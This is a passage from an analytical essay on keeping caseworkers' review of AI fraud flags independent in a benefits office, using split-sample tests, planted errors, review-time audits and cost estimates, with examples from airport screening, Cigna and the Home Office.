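2. The system must log which documents the caseworker opened and when. In her final reasons, she must mark every fact that she knows only from the tool.
3. The office must have at least one piece of evidence that the tool neither used nor selected.
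4. That evidence must support the finding of fraud itself, and not only details that would be the same if the claimant were honest.
5. The caseworker must have the authority to reject the flag and enough time to investigate it. She must explain her decision equally fully whether she agrees or disagrees with the tool, and nobody may penalize her for disagreeing.
6. Before the payment stops, the office must tell the claimant which facts count against her, which of them came from the tool, and how to reply. A caseworker must consider the reply.

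### What the clauses prevent

A locked first answer prevents anchoring if the caseworker can't guess what the tool said. If every claim she reviews is flagged, she knows the tool's answer before she opens the file, so the office must mix in unflagged claims, as the DWP does with its control group. The tool's summary has to stay hidden too, because a phrase like "regular undeclared wages" reveals as much as a score.

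To guard against contamination, a supervisor can use the log of sources to cross out each fact that came only from the tool and see whether the rest still suggests fraud. The supervisor can leave a fact in if the caseworker has checked it against something other than the tool's own account.

Outside evidence helps catch mistakes that the tool and the caseworker would both make even if she never saw its answer. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, written for the law before the 2025 Act, warns that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer can use only the data the AI used, and suggests that the reviewer might talk to the person concerned.

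The outside evidence may come from an inquiry that the flag prompted. Ms Doyle's brother was phoned only because the tool flagged her claim, but the tool doesn't control what he says, and his answer could clear her. The caseworker can still bias the inquiry by looking only for signs of guilt. She should write down beforehand which answers would count in Ms Doyle's favour, so that she can't easily explain them away afterwards.

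The fourth clause is there because evidence can be new but irrelevant to the conclusion being checked. A landlord's letter might confirm that Ms Doyle lives alone, as the tool said. That makes the tool look reliable but doesn't show whether she works. To apply the clause, the caseworker could write down the most plausible innocent explanation and ask what in the evidence would look different if it were true. If nothing comes to mind, the caseworker's evidence supports only the details, not the tool's conclusion.

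The clause on authority and penalties protects a caseworker who privately disagrees with the tool. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes a tool that recommends immigration cases for Britain's Home Office to act on. According to the group's 2025 complaint, caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office told the regulator, the ICO, that staff may accept or reject any recommendation and have no targets for either. Both accounts can be true, because rejecting a recommendation can be more work even without targets.

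Ordinary productivity targets can have the same effect. A caseworker who spends an hour disproving a flag falls behind a colleague who confirms one in a minute. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore calls for productivity targets that don't hurt the careers of staff who override a system. The office could do this by leaving the time spent on disputed flags out of its productivity figures.

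Disclosure gives the claimant a chance to respond, and she may be the only person who knows what the office has missed. Privacy International reports that people subject to the Home Office tool received no information about how it was used in their cases. The Home Office refused to give the group some details because migrants might use them to game the system. That worry is reasonable for the tool's exact rules, but the benefit office can tell Ms Doyle that the deposits look like wages without telling her how the tool weighs them.

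A right to appeal afterwards is a poor substitute for an independent check before the decision. ProPublica reports that Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 blood test, saying it was not "medically necessary". Van Terheyden, a physician, kept appealing until an outside doctor ruled in his favour, seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal against a denial of this kind.

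### Lighter requirements for smaller decisions

Applying all six clauses to every letter the office sends would be excessive, so the requirements can depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

| Decision | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest or loss of benefits | Full separation, with all six clauses | Stopping Ms Doyle's payments |
| A lesser step that is easy to reverse | At least harmonizing evidence; the caseworker may see the flag first | Calling Ms Doyle to an interview |
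| A routine step with little effect on anyone | Blind review of a random sample | Choosing which claimants get a reminder to update their details |

Two weekday visits that found Ms Doyle out are harmonizing evidence. They add little support for the claim that she has a job, but they would be enough to justify an interview, because a mistaken interview would take only a morning of her time. The evidence should still come from outside the tool, and it should be at least somewhat more likely if she has a job than if she doesn't.

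An office that can't stop a payment might get the same result through smaller steps, such as asking for documents three times and holding the money each time until they arrive. The rule should therefore treat any step that leaves a claimant without money for more than a few days as a loss of benefits. The office also shouldn't relax the requirements when the tool reports high confidence, because it can do so even when it has misread the file.

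Sampling also has a legal limit. Under the ICO's older guidance, a system falls outside the rules on solely automated decisions only if a person is meaningfully involved in every decision. If the office reviews one decision in twenty, the other nineteen are still automated. This matters if a decision the office calls routine turns out to have serious effects. The regulator is revising its guidance, and the law firm Burges Salmon gives 29 May 2026 as the closing date for comments on the draft.

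### Why the agreement rate is not enough

Once the office has a rule, it needs to find out whether the checks are independent, and asking people won't settle this. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84 percent of organizations that use AI said they checked its output, and 67 percent reported significant checking. Those answers don't show how many of the checks could have contradicted the AI.

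The log will show how often caseworkers agree with the tool, but a high rate alone isn't enough to tell whether their check is independent. Suppose caseworkers in two offices confirm 93 percent of flags. In the first office, the check is a rubber stamp. Caseworkers copy the tool's answer on four flags in five, even though nearly a third of the flags are wrong. In the second, the check is independent because caseworkers judge the claims without seeing the flags. They agree with the tool so often because they judge 94 percent of the claims correctly and 99 percent of the flags are right.

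The ICO's older guidance treats routine agreement with the AI as a warning sign if reviewers can't show that they really assessed the cases. That is a sensible reason to investigate, but the office then needs a test to distinguish reviewers who agreed after assessing the cases from reviewers who approved the AI's judgments without assessing them.

### Comparing blind and informed caseworkers

In a *split-sample test*, the office randomly divides flagged claims into two groups and shows caseworkers the flags in only one. Ideally, every caseworker handles claims from both groups, so that differences in skill can't explain a difference between the groups. The office mixes unflagged claims into the blind group but leaves them out of the calculation.

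Suppose each group contains 260 flagged claims. Blind caseworkers reject 95 of them, or 37 percent, and informed caseworkers reject 19, or 7 percent. Under the simple copying model, informed caseworkers reject a flag only when they judge the claim themselves, so the copying rate is:

1 − (informed rejection rate / blind rejection rate) = 1 − (19 / 95) = 80 percent

With samples of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 87 percent.

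But the gap may partly reflect justified learning. A flag from a good tool is evidence, and a caseworker who has doubts about a claim may be right to give way to it. The same rejection rates could come from two very different offices:

| | Tool often wrong | Tool rarely wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims among the 260 flagged | 80 | 13 |
| Rejected by blind caseworkers | 68 honest, 27 fraudulent | 11 honest, 84 fraudulent |
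| Rejected by informed caseworkers | 14 honest, 5 fraudulent | 11 honest, 8 fraudulent |

In the first office, seeing the flags led caseworkers to confirm 54 more honest claims as fraud. In the second, caseworkers who didn't see the flags were poor at recognizing fraud. Seeing the flags led caseworkers there to catch 76 fraudulent claims they would otherwise have cleared, and didn't lead them to confirm any more honest claims as fraud. The split-sample test can't be used to distinguish the two offices, because it counts rejections without measuring whether they were correct.

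### Planting errors

The office can find out by planting errors. It takes settled claims in which good evidence proved the claimant honest, changes the names and dates, and attaches a false fraud flag to each. Some caseworkers see the flags and others don't. Suppose blind caseworkers catch 85 percent of the planted errors and informed ones catch 17 percent. All the planted flags are false, so the gap can't be due to accurate information in them. Seeing the flags made informed caseworkers miss four fifths of the errors they would otherwise have caught. In the office with the better tool, both groups would catch 85 percent.

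A sensible caseworker may still accept a few false flags, because the tool is usually right and she gives it some weight. The office should therefore plant correct flags as well. If the copying model holds, blind caseworkers will wrongly clear 15 percent of fraudulent claims and informed ones only 3 percent. In the office with the weaker tool, copying prevents about 22 wrongful clearances but adds 54 wrongful confirmations. Few people would accept that trade, because a wrongful confirmation stops an honest person's benefits.

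Fifty planted errors in each group would be enough to reveal copying on this scale. At 95 percent confidence, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points for each group's catch rate and 14 points for the 68-point gap between them. The copying rate would lie between about 63 and 89 percent. These margins will be wider if a few caseworkers handle most of the planted claims. Fifty cases could not reliably distinguish a catch rate of 85 percent from one of 75. They are also too few to judge individuals, since ten caseworkers would get only five each.

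*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, recommends establishing the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and introducing a single known error. With only one error in the file, the office can tell what the caseworker caught. The protocol also compares neutral conditions with ones that explicitly ask for an audit. The office could similarly tell some caseworkers to look for errors. If caseworkers catch 17 percent of planted errors normally and 70 percent when told to look for them, they know how to find mistakes but don't usually apply that skill.

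The office also has to plant errors that test the kind of checking it wants to measure. If the loan agreement is on page 14 of the file, the test measures whether the caseworker reads the file. If only the brother knows about the loan, the test measures whether she looks for evidence outside the file, and someone will have to play the brother when she calls. The office must also keep planted claims from affecting real payments.

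### Planted threats in airport baggage

Airports have used planted cases for years. *Threat image projection* inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag. If the security officer presses a button to report it, the system immediately identifies the threat as artificial, and she checks the bag again without it. Because real bombs are rare, the planted images also keep officers in the habit of finding something. European Union rules require extra training for officers who miss too many planted images.

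In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these images, which 728 officers saw over four years at a European airport. Officers' scores on the images predicted their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An earlier study had found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this larger study is useful evidence that planted cases can measure real performance. But the airport's machines did not detect explosives automatically, so the officers had no AI answer to copy. The study therefore supports planted cases as a test of attention, but only indirectly as a test of independence.

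About 100 images per officer gave a *reliability* of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers and the rest from chance. This held only when the images were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth of them. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 adequate for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of:

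kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 170 images, and a reliability of 0.9 would take about 390. At the airport, 2.9 percent of bags contained a planted threat. At that rate, a caseworker who reviewed 30 claims a week would need more than two years to see 100 planted errors. The benefit office should therefore use planted errors mainly to test its procedure, and should not discipline anyone based on how they did on only a few.

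Planted cases can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 images from their airport, and 34 percent of the images seemed to show a technical flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images of loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of images of bags. An officer who learns to recognize the flaws may score well without getting better at finding weapons. The benefit office can reduce this risk by basing its planted errors on mistakes the tool has made.

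### What review times can show

Review times are easier to collect than either test, but they are mainly useful for identifying rubber stamps, because a long review doesn't prove independence. A very short review shows that the person can't have read the file. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit." According to ProPublica, one Cigna doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every working day, she would have had about ten seconds for each.

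Managers can also use the same records to make reviews worse. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards that showed how many of these claims they had handled. A later ProPublica report describes dashboards that allotted four minutes for deciding whether to approve expensive treatment in advance. Doctors complained that this wasn't enough time "if you want to do a good job." The benefit office should let auditors use review times to find suspiciously quick decisions, but keep managers from using those times to set speed targets.

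Besides the total time, an auditor can use the log to check whether the caseworker opened the bank statement before she locked her first answer, and how often she entered that answer within seconds. The auditor should also check what finally happened to the flags that caseworkers rejected. If a manager restores most of them, the caseworkers' independence does little for Ms Doyle. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only look like human control, and recommends checking whether reviewers could change outcomes.

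### Cost and delay

The most obvious objection to the rule is that it takes too much staff time. Suppose a proper file review takes 40 minutes. Caseworkers who copy 80 percent of 260 flags properly review only 52 claims, which takes about 35 hours. Under the rule, they would review all 260, and perhaps another 260 unflagged claims to hide which ones were flagged, which takes about 347 hours. With the extra reviews, 54 more honest people would keep their benefits, at roughly six extra hours of staff time each.

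This estimate leaves out the 22 extra fraudulent claims that blind caseworkers would clear and the time caseworkers would need to find outside evidence for the 165 claims they confirm. That evidence could also save some of the 12 honest claimants whom the blind review missed. Even with the disguise, the office would read 520 files, compared with 1,000 without a tool.

Organizations that already use two human reviewers may save money by replacing one with an AI. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* found that doing this for eye photographs, and sending disagreements to arbitration, substantially reduced human reading. In some settings, diagnoses were about as accurate as before. An office with one caseworker per claim can't save money this way because it has no second reader to replace.

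An office could also review only some of the AI's decisions. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for choosing which decisions to send to an expert while keeping the share of AI errors that escape review below a chosen limit. This would suit routine decisions, but the limit doesn't cover errors that a reviewer sees and accepts. If 90 percent of errors reach caseworkers who catch 17 percent of them, the office corrects about 15 percent of all errors. With blind caseworkers who catch 85 percent, it would correct about 77 percent.

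The office can also drop a case when a proper check would cost more than the money at stake. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped design its system, told ProPublica that the company had once found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. The benefit office could likewise drop most small suspected overpayments and investigate a random few, so that claimants don't learn that small frauds go uninvestigated.

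Delay is more serious when a flag holds up someone's first payment, because waiting does the same harm as a refusal. The rule should set a deadline after which the office must pay, even if the review is unfinished. In an emergency, police may have to act on an AI match before it is reviewed, as a hospital may with an urgent scan. They should then get a blind review within a day or two from someone who doesn't know about the arrest.

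### Caseworkers who game the check

A caseworker who finds the rule tedious could enter a guess, unlock the tool's answer and copy it. Her record would then show the guess as an independent first answer. The office could detect this with planted cases if it scores first answers as well as final ones. If she guesses by tossing a coin, her first answers will reject about half of the planted errors and about half of the correct flags.

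The office can remove most of the temptation to guess and then copy the tool by using the caseworker's first answer in the decision. If that answer conflicts with the tool's, the claim could go to another caseworker who has seen neither answer, as in the hybrid confirmation tree. The first caseworker then cannot copy the tool, and her guesses create visible extra work for her colleagues.

Other caseworkers may disagree with the tool on purpose to look independent. A caseworker who knows that blind colleagues reject 37 percent of flags could reject 37 percent at random, without opening a file, and pass the split-sample test. She would fail on planted cases, because she would catch only 37 percent of false flags and wrongly reject 37 percent of correct ones. Her agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 1, the same as a rubber stamp's. The office should therefore never set a target for disagreement,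 and it should score caseworkers on correct flags as well as false ones. The airport system's planted threats measure how many weapons an officer finds but not how many harmless bags she reports.

### Who takes the blame

When a rule requires a person's judgment, that person can also be blamed for the outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a *moral crumple zone* protects the technical system at the expense of a person who had little control over it.

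Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when the reactor was losing it. No instrument in the control room showed the level of cooling water directly, and the tank they relied on stayed full. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that news coverage concentrated on their errors and neglected the people who had designed and run the plant. A caseworker who confirms Ms Doyle's flag because the tool's summary left out a letter about the loan could be blamed in a similar way.

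*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) found that when a person and an AI share responsibility, people shift it towards the human, even when they are that human. Other studies have found that people readily blame algorithms for mistakes, so the effect probably depends on the situation.

Recording a first answer may give reviewers some legal protection. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed although an AI had correctly flagged the scan. Nearly 75 percent of the jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. The figure was 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's answer. One of the researchers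 told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes more time but reduces legal liability.

The experiment doesn't show that the order of the readings mattered, because the radiologist whom jurors treated more leniently had also read the scan an extra time. The same team had earlier found that jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for agreeing with an AI than for disagreeing with it. An employer's promise not to penalize disagreement can't remove this pressure to agree with the AI, because the promise doesn't bind a jury.

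A locked first answer could also be held against a caseworker. If she writes "honest", sees the flag and changes her answer to "fraud", the record shows she had been right about Ms Doyle and gave way. A caseworker who fears this may refuse to change her mind even when the tool has found something real. The office should accept a changed answer when she explains what persuaded her. It should also take responsibility for what she could not control, such as a missing document or a deadline that left no time to phone the brother, and the log can show when either was the cause.
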